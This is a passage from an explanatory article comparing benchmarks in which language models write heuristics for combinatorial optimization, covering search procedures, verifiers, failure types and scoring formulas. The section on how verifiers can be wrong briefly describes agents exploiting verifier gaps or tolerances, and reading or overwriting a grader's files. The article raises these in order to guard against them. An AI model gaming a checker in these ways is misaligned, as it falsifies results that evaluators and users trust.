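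The difference between FunSearch and greedy refinement is too small to mean much. A difference of about 0.08 on a single problem would be enough to produce the 0.002 gap in the average over 36 problems. Greedy refinement did slightly better on the other two measures in the table. So with 64 steps, there is no clear sign that keeping a population of programs helps.

More steps would probably not have changed the results much. Scores rose quickly at first but improved little after about 30 steps, and FunSearch levelled off after about 50.

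The choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of procedure. In an earlier version of the paper, Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model that does not reason at length before it answers. It scored 0.400 with one answer, 0.576 with best-of-64, 0.614 with greedy refinement and 0.626 with FunSearch. Even its best score, after 64 steps, was below the 0.650 that o3-mini reached with one answer at its high reasoning setting. FunSearch raised GPT-4o's score by 0.226 and o3-mini's by 0.271. *SimpleEvol* (2026) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to how the model and the framework interact, and asks which frameworks best turn improvements in the model into better heuristics.

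In FrontierCO, Feng and colleagues test three of the same procedures, and their results seem to contradict CO-Bench, where FunSearch came first and ReEvo last of the three. They report the average primal gap, the scaled distance from the best-known solution, so lower is better. With o4-mini, a 2025 model, ReEvo came first at 13.3%, followed by Self-Refine at 15.1% and FunSearch at 20.4%.

But FunSearch's poor average is largely due to dominating set, where its program had an average gap of 42% on the easy instances and 95% on the hard ones, while the other two procedures stayed below 8% on both. Averaged over the other seven problems, FunSearch comes first at 13.5%, ahead of ReEvo at 14.2% and Self-Refine at 16.4%. Each procedure contributed one final program per problem, and Feng and colleagues suspect that another run could produce quite a different strategy. A ranking that depends on a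 single program is weak evidence of which procedure is best, and finding out would take repeated runs.

### Why evolutionary search did worse in HeuriGym

In HeuriGym, Chen and colleagues compared the plain feedback loop with three evolutionary frameworks, all using the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each evolutionary framework ran for ten iterations with a population of ten and produced hundreds of programs, while the plain loop produced ten. HeuriGym's main score, QYI, combines solution quality with the share of instances solved feasibly, and a score of 1 represents expert performance.

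| Procedure | QYI | Instances solved feasibly within ten iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain feedback loop | 0.617 | 65.1% |
| HSEvo | about 0.45 | 50.0% |
| EoH | about 0.45 | 49.5% |
| ReEvo | about 0.45 | 47.7% |

Chen and colleagues blame mainly the lack of feedback. The frameworks did not pass error messages or the verifier's results back to the model, or preserve context between iterations, so the model kept patching the same flawed initial program. Chen and colleagues also point to the length of the programs, which typically run to over 300 lines, far more than the frameworks were built for. With programs this long, a population larger than ten made the prompt exceed the model's context window on most of the problems.

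Program length alone cannot explain the disagreement with CO-Bench. CO-Bench also requires the model to write a complete algorithm, and EoH did as well there as greedy refinement. Its programs may be shorter, partly because the benchmark loads the data for them, whereas a HeuriGym program has to read its own input files. But length probably makes the lack of feedback more harmful. When a model fills in a short scoring function inside a working template, nearly every candidate runs, and a single number is enough to rank them. In a complete program of 300 lines, one wrong line can cause a failure, and a score of zero does not show the model which line is wrong.

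The lack of feedback fits the results better. The three frameworks search differently but reached almost the same QYI, which suggests that something they have in common limited their scores. They produced far more programs than the plain loop, so the cause was not a shortage of attempts.

Progress is possible without feedback. In CO-Bench, best-of-64 gives the model no feedback, yet it raised o3-mini's score by 0.203. The frameworks in HeuriGym probably made some progress too, since they found feasible solutions for about half the instances, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's first program in the plain loop did so for only 20%. The claim that the model patched a flawed program without real progress therefore seems too strong.

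The two benchmarks also differed in how they set up their comparisons. Sun and colleagues adapted each procedure to their setting before comparing them. Chen and colleagues compared a loop that had execution feedback with frameworks that lacked it, so their result does not show that evolutionary search itself is worse. The models and problems also differed, and either could account for part of the disagreement. The obvious experiment would be to rerun EoH and ReEvo on HeuriGym with the same error messages and verifier results as the plain loop.

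In an ablation, HeuriGym varied the number of feedback rounds and demonstration instances to see how much each contributed to Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance on pickup and delivery.

| Demonstration instances | Feedback rounds | QYI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.283 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.235 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.235 |

Ten rounds without demonstrations gave the same score as one round with five demonstrations. In the published prompts, the demonstration instances first appear in the feedback on the first program, so a model with only one round apparently never sees them. The extra revisions without demonstrations brought no measurable gain in this experiment, which makes sense if the model needs results from actual instances to improve its program.

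This supports Chen and colleagues' emphasis on feedback, although the ablation covers only one model and one problem. Ten rounds may be too few for a difficult problem, because the score was still rising between the fifth and tenth rounds.

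## How solutions are checked for feasibility

Each suite has its own verifier, the code that checks whether a solution is feasible. The verifier reads the instance and the proposed solution, then tests the constraints one after another. The result doesn't depend on how the program found the solution.

### A worked example

Take the circuit from the previous section, with its two three-cycle multiplications, n1 and n2, and the one-cycle subtraction, n3, that needs both results. Suppose now that the chip has only one multiplier. The description of operator scheduling in *HeuriGym* then leads to these constraints:

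- Every operation has a start time, which is a whole number of cycles from 0 upwards.
- If operation j needs the result of operation i, then tᵢ + dᵢ ≤ tⱼ, where t is an operation's start time and d is the number of cycles it takes.
- In every cycle, the number of operations that use a multiplier is at most the number of multipliers, and likewise for every other type of unit. An operation uses its unit for as long as it runs.

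| Start of n1 | Start of n2 | Start of n3 | Finishes after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 cycles | Infeasible: two multiplications share one multiplier |
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 cycles | Infeasible: n3 starts before n2 has finished |
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 cycles | Feasible |

The four-cycle schedule was the best for a chip with two multipliers. It still puts the operations in the right order, but the chip now has only one multiplier, and the schedule uses it for both multiplications in cycles 0, 1 and 2. A feasible schedule takes at least seven cycles, because the two multiplications occupy the multiplier for six and the subtraction must come after both.

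In HeuriGym, verifier.py first checks whether a solution is valid, and evaluator.py then calculates its cost, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM-Crafted Heuristics in Combinatorial Optimization*, a catalogue page that reproduces the documentation of HeuriGym's code. The seven-cycle schedule passes the verifier, and the evaluator returns 7. The four-cycle schedule fails, so it gets no credit for finishing early. The verifier returns a diagnostic message, for example that cycle 0 needs two multipliers and the chip has one.

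### What happens to a failed instance

CO-Bench gives a failed instance a score of 0. FrontierCO measures the primal gap, where lower is better, and assigns a failed instance a gap of 1, the worst possible value. Both suites average failures together with poor solutions, so a poor average alone does not show which of the two caused it.

HeuriGym reports failures separately and distinguishes three stages. A program passes stage I if it runs with the available libraries and can read and write files. It passes stage II if it produces output in the right format before the time limit, and stage III if the verifier accepts the solution. Chen and colleagues define the share of instances that pass stage s within i rounds as

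SOLVEₛ@i = (1/N) Σₙ 1(instance n passes stage s in at least one of the first i rounds),

where N is the number of instances and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The results for the nine models, all released between late 2024 and mid-2025, were as follows.

| Model | Feasible solution in round 1 | Feasible solution within 10 rounds | Output in time within 10 rounds | Program ran within 10 rounds |
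|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 53.2% | 74.8% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 73.4% | 88.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.2% | 67.4% | 83.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.2% | 65.1% | 89.4% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.2% | 60.1% | 97.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.2% | 46.8% | 87.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.5% | 45.9% | 86.2% | 100% |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 6.0% | 35.8% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
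| LLaMA-3.3 | 20.6% | 33.9% | 78.4% | 99.5% |

Within ten rounds, nearly every model could write a program that ran, but satisfying the constraints was harder. OpenAI's o4-mini-high produced output in time for every instance, so its remaining failures were all solutions that the verifier rejected. On more than a third of the instances, the verifier rejected every solution from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

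These failures were concentrated in a few problems. In HeuriGym's per-problem results, o4-mini-high never solved 55 of the 218 instances: all 24 in global routing, 29 of the 30 in pickup and delivery, and two in protein design. Gemini 2.5 Flash had quite different weaknesses, solving 29 of the 30 pickup and delivery instances but none in technology mapping or airline crew pairing.

In 48 of the 81 model-problem pairs, the share of instances solved within ten rounds was either 0% or 100%. This makes sense because one program handles all the instances of a problem, so a misunderstood rule will usually spoil every solution. The overall percentages therefore rest on less evidence than 218 independent instances would provide. For example, one good program for pickup and delivery would have raised o4-mini-high's rate from 75% to as much as 88%.

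SOLVE also somewhat overstates the models' performance, because it combines successes from different rounds. When Chen and colleagues used only the round with the highest QYI for each problem, o4-mini-high's share of feasible instances was 69.3%.

No model solved any of the 24 global routing instances, although three produced output for all of them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the problem. But a mistake in the problem description could have the same effect, because every model would then follow the wrong rules. Such a mistake is less likely here, since the models could have discovered it through ten rounds of error messages, but the pass rates alone cannot rule it out.

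### Validity in CO-Bench

Sun and colleagues apply a stricter test, counting a problem as validly solved only if the program returns a feasible solution within the time limit for every test instance. The best agents, all using the early-2025 model o3-mini, solved 20 of the 36 problems (56%) by this standard. The classical solvers that Sun and colleagues selected and tuned as a baseline solved 22 (61%). Models that gave one answer without feedback did worse, ranging from two problems (Llama 3.3 70B) to 15 (OpenAI's o1 at its high reasoning setting).

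A rule this strict is a poor measure of how often a program fails. A program that failed on 1% of instances at random would have only a 0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 16% chance of passing all 180 instances, the average number per problem.

The average scores suggest that many of the failures were partial. Greedy refinement scored 0.840 over all 36 problems. Even if it scored a perfect 1 on its 20 valid problems, it must have averaged at least 0.64 on the other 16. No instance can score more than 1, so its programs for those 16 problems must have produced feasible solutions for at least 64% of the instances on average.

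How much an occasional failure matters depends on the use. A planner who runs a program once a day and checks the result can tolerate one, especially with a simpler program as a fallback. The stricter measure matters more to someone building the program into an automatic system. By that measure, the agents were only two problems behind the classical baseline, which failed at least once on 14 problems.

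### Why programs fail

Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of five agents into code errors, constraint violations and timeouts. Code errors, which are bugs that keep the program from running, were the least common. Greedy refinement and ReEvo more often violated constraints, while FunSearch, AIDE and best-of-64 more often timed out.

*HeuriGym* lists four common types of error: calls to library functions that do not exist or are out of date, faulty logic in an otherwise reasonable algorithm, misunderstood constraints, and timeouts. In its examples, a program by o4-mini called Python's "random" module as if it were a function, and one by LLaMA-4 Maverick changed a dictionary while looping over it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its fourth program for operator scheduling, imported Google's optimization library OR-Tools, although the prompt allowed only three other external libraries. CO-Bench, by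 contrast, lets agents use OR-Tools.

Error messages usually point directly to slips of this kind, and the table above shows that most models overcame them. Faulty logic and misunderstood constraints are harder to tell apart. A program that ignores a van's capacity and one that adds up the parcels incorrectly may both overload the van. The verifier detects only the overload, so someone has to read the code to find the cause.

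A program can time out because it uses a good method without limiting how many options it considers. In HeuriGym's technology mapping problem, the appendix shows that o4-mini-high's first program already used dynamic programming, as the expert method does, although the main text describes the model's early attempts as naive. The program listed every piece of the circuit that would fit into one lookup table, and the number of such pieces grows exponentially. Its solutions were good when it finished, but it solved only 45% of the instances. Within five rounds, the model had solved all of them.

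The programming language may also matter. Chen and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a technology mapping program in C++, which usually runs much faster than Python. Its first C++ program solved 77% of the instances, compared with 74% for its Python programs after ten rounds, though solution quality was much lower (0.35 against 0.64). Chen and colleagues credit the speed of C++ with avoiding timeouts. Timeouts can't be the whole explanation, because the first Python program had already failed at stage I, before the time limit became relevant. The comparison covers one model and one problem, and the numbers of solved instances differ by only one out of 31.

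### The effect of sampling temperature

A language model writes its program one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token. This setting is unrelated to the temperature in simulated annealing. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, they have 94% and 6% at T = 0.5. At T = 0, the model always picks the most likely token.

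Chen and colleagues expected a higher temperature to produce more varied and sometimes better algorithms, but also more programs that break a rule. They measured this with the two components of QYI. Yield is the share of instances with a feasible solution, and quality is how close those feasible solutions come to the expert's. They could not vary the temperature of o4-mini-high, which OpenAI fixes at 1. The other eight models gave these results:

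| Model | Yield at T = 0 | Yield at T = 1 | Quality at T = 0 | Quality at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA-3.3 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
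| Qwen3-235B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

*HeuriGym* calls this a fundamental trade-off between quality and yield, which seems too strong. Yield fell for seven of the eight models, but quality rose for only four of those, and one of the four, LLaMA-3.3, barely improved. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and LLaMA-4 Maverick got worse on both measures, while Qwen3 improved on both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did better on both measures at the intermediate temperature of 0.5 than at 0.

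Part of the gain in quality may also arise because the quality average excludes infeasible solutions. Suppose a program solves five easy instances with a quality of 0.9 and five hard ones with 0.5, for a yield of 1 and an average quality of 0.7. If a new version produces infeasible solutions for all the hard instances and does no better on the easy ones, yield drops to 0.5 but average quality rises to 0.9. Testing whether a higher temperature leads to better algorithms would require comparing quality on instances that the programs solved at both temperatures.

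Another change to the sampling had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Chen and colleagues drew two programs per round for five rounds, instead of one per round for ten, yield fell from 0.65 to 0.57, quality rose from 0.67 to 0.77, and QYI barely changed.

### How a verifier can be wrong

A verifier is also a program and can contain mistakes. Agents get scores that are too low if it rejects feasible solutions. Accepting infeasible solutions can do more damage, because breaking a constraint often improves the objective value and the agent keeps whichever program scores best. A program that exploits a gap in the verifier, even by accident, will therefore tend to beat programs that produce feasible solutions, and greedy refinement will build on it.

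The simplest defect is a missing check. In the example with one multiplier, a verifier that did not count multipliers would accept the four-cycle schedule. Constraints that seem too obvious to state are especially easy to miss. If the verifier checked only the operations listed in the solution file, a program could leave out the subtraction and finish in six cycles. If it accepted negative start times, a program could shift the whole schedule earlier and get a finish time below zero.

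The verifier's rules can also differ from a reasonable reading of the problem description. HeuriGym's published description of operator scheduling limits how many operations can "use" a type of unit in each cycle, but it leaves unclear whether a multiplication uses its multiplier for all three cycles. The example above assumes that it does. Some real multipliers are pipelined and can start a new multiplication in every cycle while earlier ones are still in progress. With one pipelined multiplier, n1 could start at cycle 0, n2 at cycle 1 and n3 at cycle 4, and the circuit would finish in five cycles instead of seven. The example in the description fits both readings, because it has two multiplications and two multipliers. A model that chose the wrong reading would have to work out the intended one from the verifier's messages.

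Rounding causes another kind of error. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so in Python 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3. A strict verifier would reject a solution that puts loads of 0.1 and 0.2 tonnes in a van with a capacity of 0.3 tonnes. Verifiers usually avoid this by allowing a tolerance, a small margin by which a solution may exceed a limit, but an optimizer may exploit that margin. In one CO-Bench problem, the program packs circles of different sizes into a larger circle. If the verifier lets circles overlap by a thousandth of a unit, a program may pack in slightly more than would really fit. A tiny improvement on a best-known packing could therefore come from either a better arrangement or the tolerance.

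A verifier can't simply rely on a solver's report that a solution is feasible. By default, the solver Gurobi treats a value as whole if it is within 0.00001 of a whole number. Suppose a model of a warehouse problem uses a variable y, which is 1 if a warehouse is open and 0 if it is closed, and limits deliveries from the warehouse to 1,000,000 × y. If y = 0.00001, Gurobi can treat y as 0, meaning the warehouse is closed, and still accept a plan that delivers 10 units from it. The benchmark therefore has to check the final plan independently, with a tolerance suited to the units of the problem.

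Even a correct verifier is of little use if the agent can interfere with it. A program with access to the grader's files could read the reference values or overwrite the result, and an agent that can read the verifier's code could look for cases it does not cover. CO-Bench's separate evaluation system is meant to prevent both, but an agent can still learn something about what the verifier accepts from the scores of its 64 submissions. HeuriGym also leaves the verifier's code out of its prompts, but the code is public, so later models may have seen it in training.

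Chen and colleagues had a second person confirm that each expert solver reproduces its published results and passes the verifier. This is a good way to find out whether the verifier wrongly rejects feasible solutions, but it can't show whether the verifier wrongly accepts infeasible ones, because the expert solutions are feasible. Testing for that requires solutions that deliberately violate each constraint, at least one per constraint. Known limits on the objective value also help. For example, any schedule for the one-multiplier circuit that appears to take fewer than seven cycles must be the result of an error in the evaluation.

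Researchers can also prove mathematically that a checker is correct. In a thesis at Delft University of Technology, ten Brink (2025) does this for parts of a checker for constraint programming, a family of exact methods whose solvers are complex and prone to bugs. The checker tests whether a solver is right to claim that a problem has no solution, which is harder than checking feasibility. A verifier for schedules or delivery routes is much simpler, and careful testing may be enough. A proof would also show only that the code matches its formal specification. If the specification did not require every operation to have a start time, a verifier proved correct would still accept a schedule that left out an operation.

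## How solution quality is turned into a score

After the verifier accepts a solution, the benchmark converts its objective value into a score. Raw values can't be meaningfully averaged across problems because they are in different units, such as clock cycles and kilometres. All three suites therefore compare each value with a reference for the same instance. CO-Bench and FrontierCO use the optimum or the best-known solution, and HeuriGym uses an expert program's solution.

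### Scoring a single solution

Suppose the reference tour for a traveling salesman instance is 100 km long, and an agent's program finds one of 120 km. Sun and colleagues score it in CO-Bench with the ratio

s = min(|h|, |h\*|) / max(|h|, |h\*|),

where h is the objective value the program found, h\* is the reference, and the vertical bars mean that minus signs are ignored. The tour scores 100/120 = 0.833. Because the formula always divides the smaller value by the larger, it also works for maximization. An independent set of 15 nodes scores 15/18 = 0.833 if the best-known set has 18.

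For FrontierCO, Feng and colleagues use the primal gap, where lower is better:

gap = |c − c\*| / max(|c|, |c\*|),

where c is the cost the program found and c\* is the reference. The gap is 1 if the solution is infeasible or if c and c\* have opposite signs. They turn maximization into minimization by changing the sign, so an independent set of 15 nodes has a cost of −15. The 120 km tour has a gap of 20/120, or 16.7%. Whenever c and c\* have the same sign, the primal gap is exactly 1 minus the CO-Bench ratio, so the two suites measure the same thing.

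Papers on routing usually divide by the reference instead:

routing gap = (c − c\*) / c\*.

The routing gap for the same tour is 20/100 = 20%. The routing gap has no upper limit, while the primal gap of a feasible tour is always below 100%. A routing gap of r corresponds to a primal gap of r/(1 + r).

HeuriGym scores a single feasible solution as min(1, c\*/c), where c is the solution's cost and c\* is the cost of the expert's solution. For the 120 km tour, this is again 0.833. The formulas give the following results for other tours, all with a reference of 100 km.

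| Tour found | CO-Bench ratio | Primal gap | Routing gap | HeuriGym quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 km | 0.950 | 5.0% | −5% | 1 |
| 100 km | 1 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 101 km | 0.990 | 1.0% | 1% | 0.990 |
| 120 km | 0.833 | 16.7% | 20% | 0.833 |
| 200 km | 0.500 | 50% | 100% | 0.500 |
| 400 km | 0.250 | 75% | 300% | 0.250 |
| Infeasible | 0 | 100% | None | Left out of the average |

The two gaps are nearly equal for good solutions. The neural network LEHD's earlier result of 0.72% is a routing gap, which converts to a primal gap of 0.71%. Its 77% on FrontierCO's hard instances does not describe the length of a typical LEHD tour, because that figure includes instances on which LEHD ran out of time or memory and received a gap of 100%.

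Ratios work badly when the best value is zero or close to it. In CO-Bench's aircraft landing problem, the objective is the total penalty for landing planes early or late. If every plane can land exactly on time, the best penalty is 0, and a plan with a penalty of 1 scores 0, the same as a program that crashes. A perfect plan gives 0/0, which the printed formula does not define. An empty independent set is feasible but has a gap of exactly 1 under the formula of Feng and colleagues, who write that every feasible solution has a gap below 1.

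### From instances to a benchmark score

CO-Bench averages scores over the instances of each problem, counting failures as zero, and then over the 36 problems, so every problem counts equally. FrontierCO's overall averages give each test set the same weight, so the 10 hard vehicle-routing instances together count as much as the 60 easy job-shop instances.

*HeuriGym* separates quality from reliability. Let N be the number of instances of a problem and N̂ the number for which the program returned a feasible solution. Then

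Quality = (1/N̂) Σₙ min(1, c\*ₙ/cₙ), summed over the N̂ feasible solutions,

Yield = N̂/N,

QYI = (1 + β²) · Quality · Yield / (β² · Quality + Yield).

β sets the weight of yield relative to quality. Chen and colleagues use β = 1, which makes QYI the harmonic mean, 2 · Quality · Yield / (Quality + Yield). The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of two numbers, so a program with a quality of 0.9 and a yield of 0.1 has a QYI of 0.18, while the ordinary mean would be 0.5. Unlike the SOLVE rates, yield counts only the feasible solutions of a single round. A model's overall score is the average of its QYIs on the nine problems, weighted by each problem's number of instances.

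To see how failures affect each formula's score, suppose the program runs on ten instances, each with a reference length of 100 km. It finds a 120 km tour on eight and fails on the other two.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CO-Bench average | 8 × 0.833 / 10 | 0.667 |
| FrontierCO average gap | (8 × 16.7% + 2 × 100%) / 10 | 33.3% |
| Routing gap, feasible tours only | 20 / 100 | 20% |
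| HeuriGym quality | 100 / 120 | 0.833 |
| HeuriGym yield | 8 / 10 | 0.800 |
| QYI | 2 × 0.833 × 0.8 / 1.633 | 0.816 |

No tour in this example beats the reference, so the CO-Bench average equals quality times yield. QYI divides that product by the arithmetic mean of quality and yield. Because that mean is at most 1, QYI is never lower than the product, and here it is 0.15 higher. A QYI of 0.8 is therefore a weaker result than a CO-Bench average of 0.8 on the same instances.

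The standard deviations in FrontierCO's detailed results help distinguish programs that are consistently mediocre from programs that solve some instances well and others terribly. The dominating-set program that FunSearch produced with o4-mini in 2025 had an average gap of 41.8% on the easy graphs, with a standard deviation of 48.7 percentage points, which is close to the maximum possible for gaps between 0 and 100% with that average. Gaps near 100% on eight of the 20 graphs and about 3% on the other twelve would produce almost exactly these figures. A program that fails in this way might need one bug fixed. Self-Refine's program for easy facility location had an average gap of 27.1% with a standard deviation of only 10.8 points, so it was fairly poor on nearly every instance and probably needs a better algorithm.

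### Near-best solutions and head-to-head comparisons

Sun and colleagues also report a survival rate, the share of test instances on which a program scores above 99% of the reference. If the reference tour is 100 km, a tour of 101 km just qualifies and one of 102 km does not. The program in the example has a survival rate of 0, although its average score is 0.667. On the benchmark's project page, they describe the survival rate as a weighted metric that combines quality and constraint satisfaction. This is probably a loose description of the same metric, because the figures for the leading agents match those in the paper.

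The 1% threshold is stricter for some problems than for others. If the best packing uses 50 bins, a packing with 51 bins scores 0.98 and fails. When the objective is a whole number below about 100, only an exact match with the reference can pass.

In an earlier version of the paper, Sun and colleagues added a Bradley-Terry score, which statisticians developed to rank competitors from paired comparisons. Every pair of programs competes on every instance. The higher score wins, and a tie gives each side half a win. The method then assigns each program i a strength θᵢ so that the probability of i beating j is

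P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

To find the strengths, Sun and colleagues start with θ = 1 for every program and repeatedly replace each θᵢ with

Wᵢ / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)],

where Wᵢ is the number of wins for i and nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j. They stop when the values no longer change noticeably.

Suppose the example program, with its eight tours of 120 km and two failures, competes with a rival that finds a tour of 125 km on all ten instances. The example program wins eight comparisons and loses two. Its strength becomes 8 / (10/2) = 1.6 and the rival's becomes 2 / (10/2) = 0.4, and further rounds don't change these values. The predicted chance that the example program wins is 1.6/2 = 80%, which matches its eight wins in ten. But the rival has the better CO-Bench average, 0.800 against 0.667, and the better QYI, 0.889 against 0.816. Bradley-Terry scores ignore the margin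 of each win, so the rival ranks lower even though it lost eight comparisons narrowly and won the other two by a large margin.

Similarly, among the models that gave a single answer without feedback, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, both from early 2025, had nearly the same average score, 0.650 and 0.649. Their Bradley-Terry scores were 0.92 and 1.45, which implies that o3-mini would win 61% of their comparisons. Claude's wins were probably by larger margins. Weighting may also play a role, since the comparisons are made on individual instances, so problems with many instances count for more.

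The strengths are meaningful only relative to one another. Greedy refinement with o3-mini scored 5.80 and best-of-64 scored 2.82, which means that greedy refinement would win about 67% of the comparisons between them, not that it is twice as good.

### Rankings that depend on the formula

Suppose agent A solves every instance with a quality of 0.60, while agent B solves 77% of instances with a quality of 0.77 and fails on the rest.

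| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Yield | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Average with zeros for failures | 0.600 | 0.593 |
| QYI with β = 1 | 0.750 | 0.770 |
| QYI with β = 1.2 | 0.785 | 0.770 |

A scores higher on the average with zeros, and B scores higher on QYI. A's perfect yield can't fully make up for its low quality, because the harmonic mean penalizes the imbalance between the two. Raising β from 1 to 1.2 gives slightly more weight to yield, which puts A ahead of B again with the same solutions.

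Which agent is better depends on what happens after a failure. If a company has a simple backup program that reaches a quality of 0.5 on every instance, B and the backup together average 0.593 + 0.23 × 0.5 = 0.708, well ahead of A. If a failure means the vans stay in the depot, A is the safer choice. Neither formula accounts for what happens after a failure, so separate figures for quality and yield are more useful to a buyer than QYI alone.

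With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ranking the three methods by average score gives the reverse of their order by survival rate. FunSearch had the highest average score, followed by greedy refinement and best-of-64, but it had the lowest survival rate, at 17.6%, against 20.9% for greedy refinement and 21.5% for best-of-64. FunSearch apparently improved many weak results without producing more solutions close to the best known.

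### Solutions that beat the reference

A best-known solution may not be optimal, so a program can find a better one. If the reference is 100 km and the program finds a tour of 95 km, CO-Bench's printed formula gives 95/100 = 0.95. A program that matches the reference scores 1, and one that finds a tour of 105.3 km scores the same 0.95 as the 95 km tour. The 95 km tour would also fail the 99% test for the survival rate if Sun and colleagues compute that rate from the same ratio.

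This could affect the search as well as the final score. If the development score follows the printed formula, shortening a solution from 100 km to 95 km will lower the score from 1 to 0.95. An agent that uses greedy refinement will then go back to the worse program.

The released code may not follow the formula. In the earlier version of the paper, Sun and colleagues report that agents surpassed the best-known solutions on three problems. The printed ratio cannot exceed 1, so they must have compared objective values directly or calculated the score differently in their code. Each problem has its own evaluation function, so the code could also score improvements differently from one problem to another. Anyone claiming a record on CO-Bench should therefore report the objective value, not just the score.

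FrontierCO's printed formula has the same defect, because it takes the absolute value of the difference. A tour 5% shorter than the reference has a primal gap of 5%, with no sign to show that it is an improvement. The formula can still show that a program outperforms a classical solver, as long as both produce worse solutions than the references. Under that condition, for example, FunSearch's average gap of 6.5% on the hard vehicle-routing instances is better than the 6.7% of the classical solver HGS.

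HeuriGym caps quality at 1, so the 95 km tour scores the same as a 100 km tour. The cap also means that a program that matches the expert's average cost can score below 1, because gains on some instances don't offset losses on others. Suppose the expert's cost is always 100 and the program's cost is 95 on half the instances and 105 on the other half. The program's capped quality is (1 + 0.952)/2 = 0.976. CO-Bench's ratio would give 0.951, about the same as for a program that is 5% worse than the reference on every instance.

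Chen and colleagues mention an uncapped version, which would give this program (1.053 + 0.952)/2 = 1.003. But without a cap, a single weak reference can dominate the average. A program that scores 0.5 on nine instances and finds a solution ten times better than the expert's on the tenth has an uncapped quality of 1.45. It is safer to keep the cap and report separately how many references the program beat and by how much.

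Once someone beats a reference, the benchmark's maintainers also have to decide whether to replace it. Replacing a 100 km reference tour with a 95 km one lowers the ratio for a 120 km tour from 0.833 to 0.792. Scores from different years are comparable only if they use the same references.

### What a QYI of 0.6 means

Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall QYI in HeuriGym's main experiments, at 0.62. Very different programs can have the same QYI, so this score does not support *HeuriGym*'s interpretation that the model's solutions are on average "just 60% as effective" as the expert's.

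| Program | Quality | Yield | QYI | Average with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the expert, but often fails | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Balanced | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Never fails, but finds poor solutions | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.45 |

When the first program produces a solution, that solution is as good as the expert's. The third program always produces a solution, but its solutions have about 2.2 times the cost of the expert's. If failures count as zero, each of the three programs averages less than half the expert's performance, so by that measure the 60% is too high. If only feasible solutions count, the 60% can be too low or too high.

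An overall QYI is even harder to interpret because it averages nine problems. No model solved global routing, which accounts for 11% of the instances, so even a model that matched the expert on everything else would have scored only 0.89. Without global routing, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score would rise from 0.62 to 0.69. The overall score also can't be calculated from a model's overall quality and yield, because averaging the QYIs of separate problems gives a different result from calculating one QYI from the averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall quality and yield were 0.67 and 0.65, which have a harmonic mean of 0.66 rather than 0.62.

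### What a gap of 1% means

Feng and colleagues caution that the size of a gap does not directly show how difficult an instance is, especially when the optimum is unknown. For example, a program with a 1% gap is far behind on FrontierCO's easy traveling-salesman instances, where the classical solver LKH-3 averages 0.03%. The same gap would be a major advance on the hard vehicle-routing instances, where no tested solver got below 6.5% in an hour.

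For some instances, a gap of 1% is impossible. The best independent set in the complement of the DIMACS graph C4000.5 has 18 nodes, so a program that finds one with 17 has a gap of 5.6%. The optimum for the largest BHOSLIB graph is 100 nodes and IRIDIA's 2015 record is 98, so a program with a gap of 1% would have broken the record.

The gap also depends on the problem's formulation. The nodes outside an independent set form a vertex cover, a set that includes at least one end of every link, so finding the largest independent set is equivalent to finding the smallest vertex cover. In the 4,000-node graph above, an independent set of 17 nodes instead of 18 leaves a vertex cover of 3,983 nodes instead of 3,982. The same solution therefore has a gap of 5.6% as an independent set and 0.025% as a vertex cover.

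An unavoidable amount included in every solution's total can shrink a gap in the same way. In the small delivery example at the beginning, the best plan took 34 blocks and the other feasible plan 36, a primal gap of 5.6%. If each of the two vans also had to drive 100 blocks from a garage to the depot and 100 blocks back, the totals would be 434 and 436 blocks. The gap would fall to 0.46%, even though the worse plan would still be two blocks longer.

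Whether that waste matters depends on what a unit of the objective is worth. Chen and colleagues say they favoured fields where even small gains bring large benefits. One percent is $5 million for an airline that spends $500 million a year on its crews, and about a third of a block on the 34-block delivery plan.

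## Where reference solutions and baseline solvers come from

Researchers can compare an agent's program with a reference value or a baseline solver. A reference value is the best objective value on record for an instance, however long it took to find. A baseline solver is an existing program that the researchers run under the benchmark's time limit. For FrontierCO's hard traveling-salesman instances, for example, the reference values come from the LKH solver's website, and the baseline is a run of LKH-3 that came within 2.9% of those values on average. A program that came within 2% on average would have beaten the baseline without matching the reference values.

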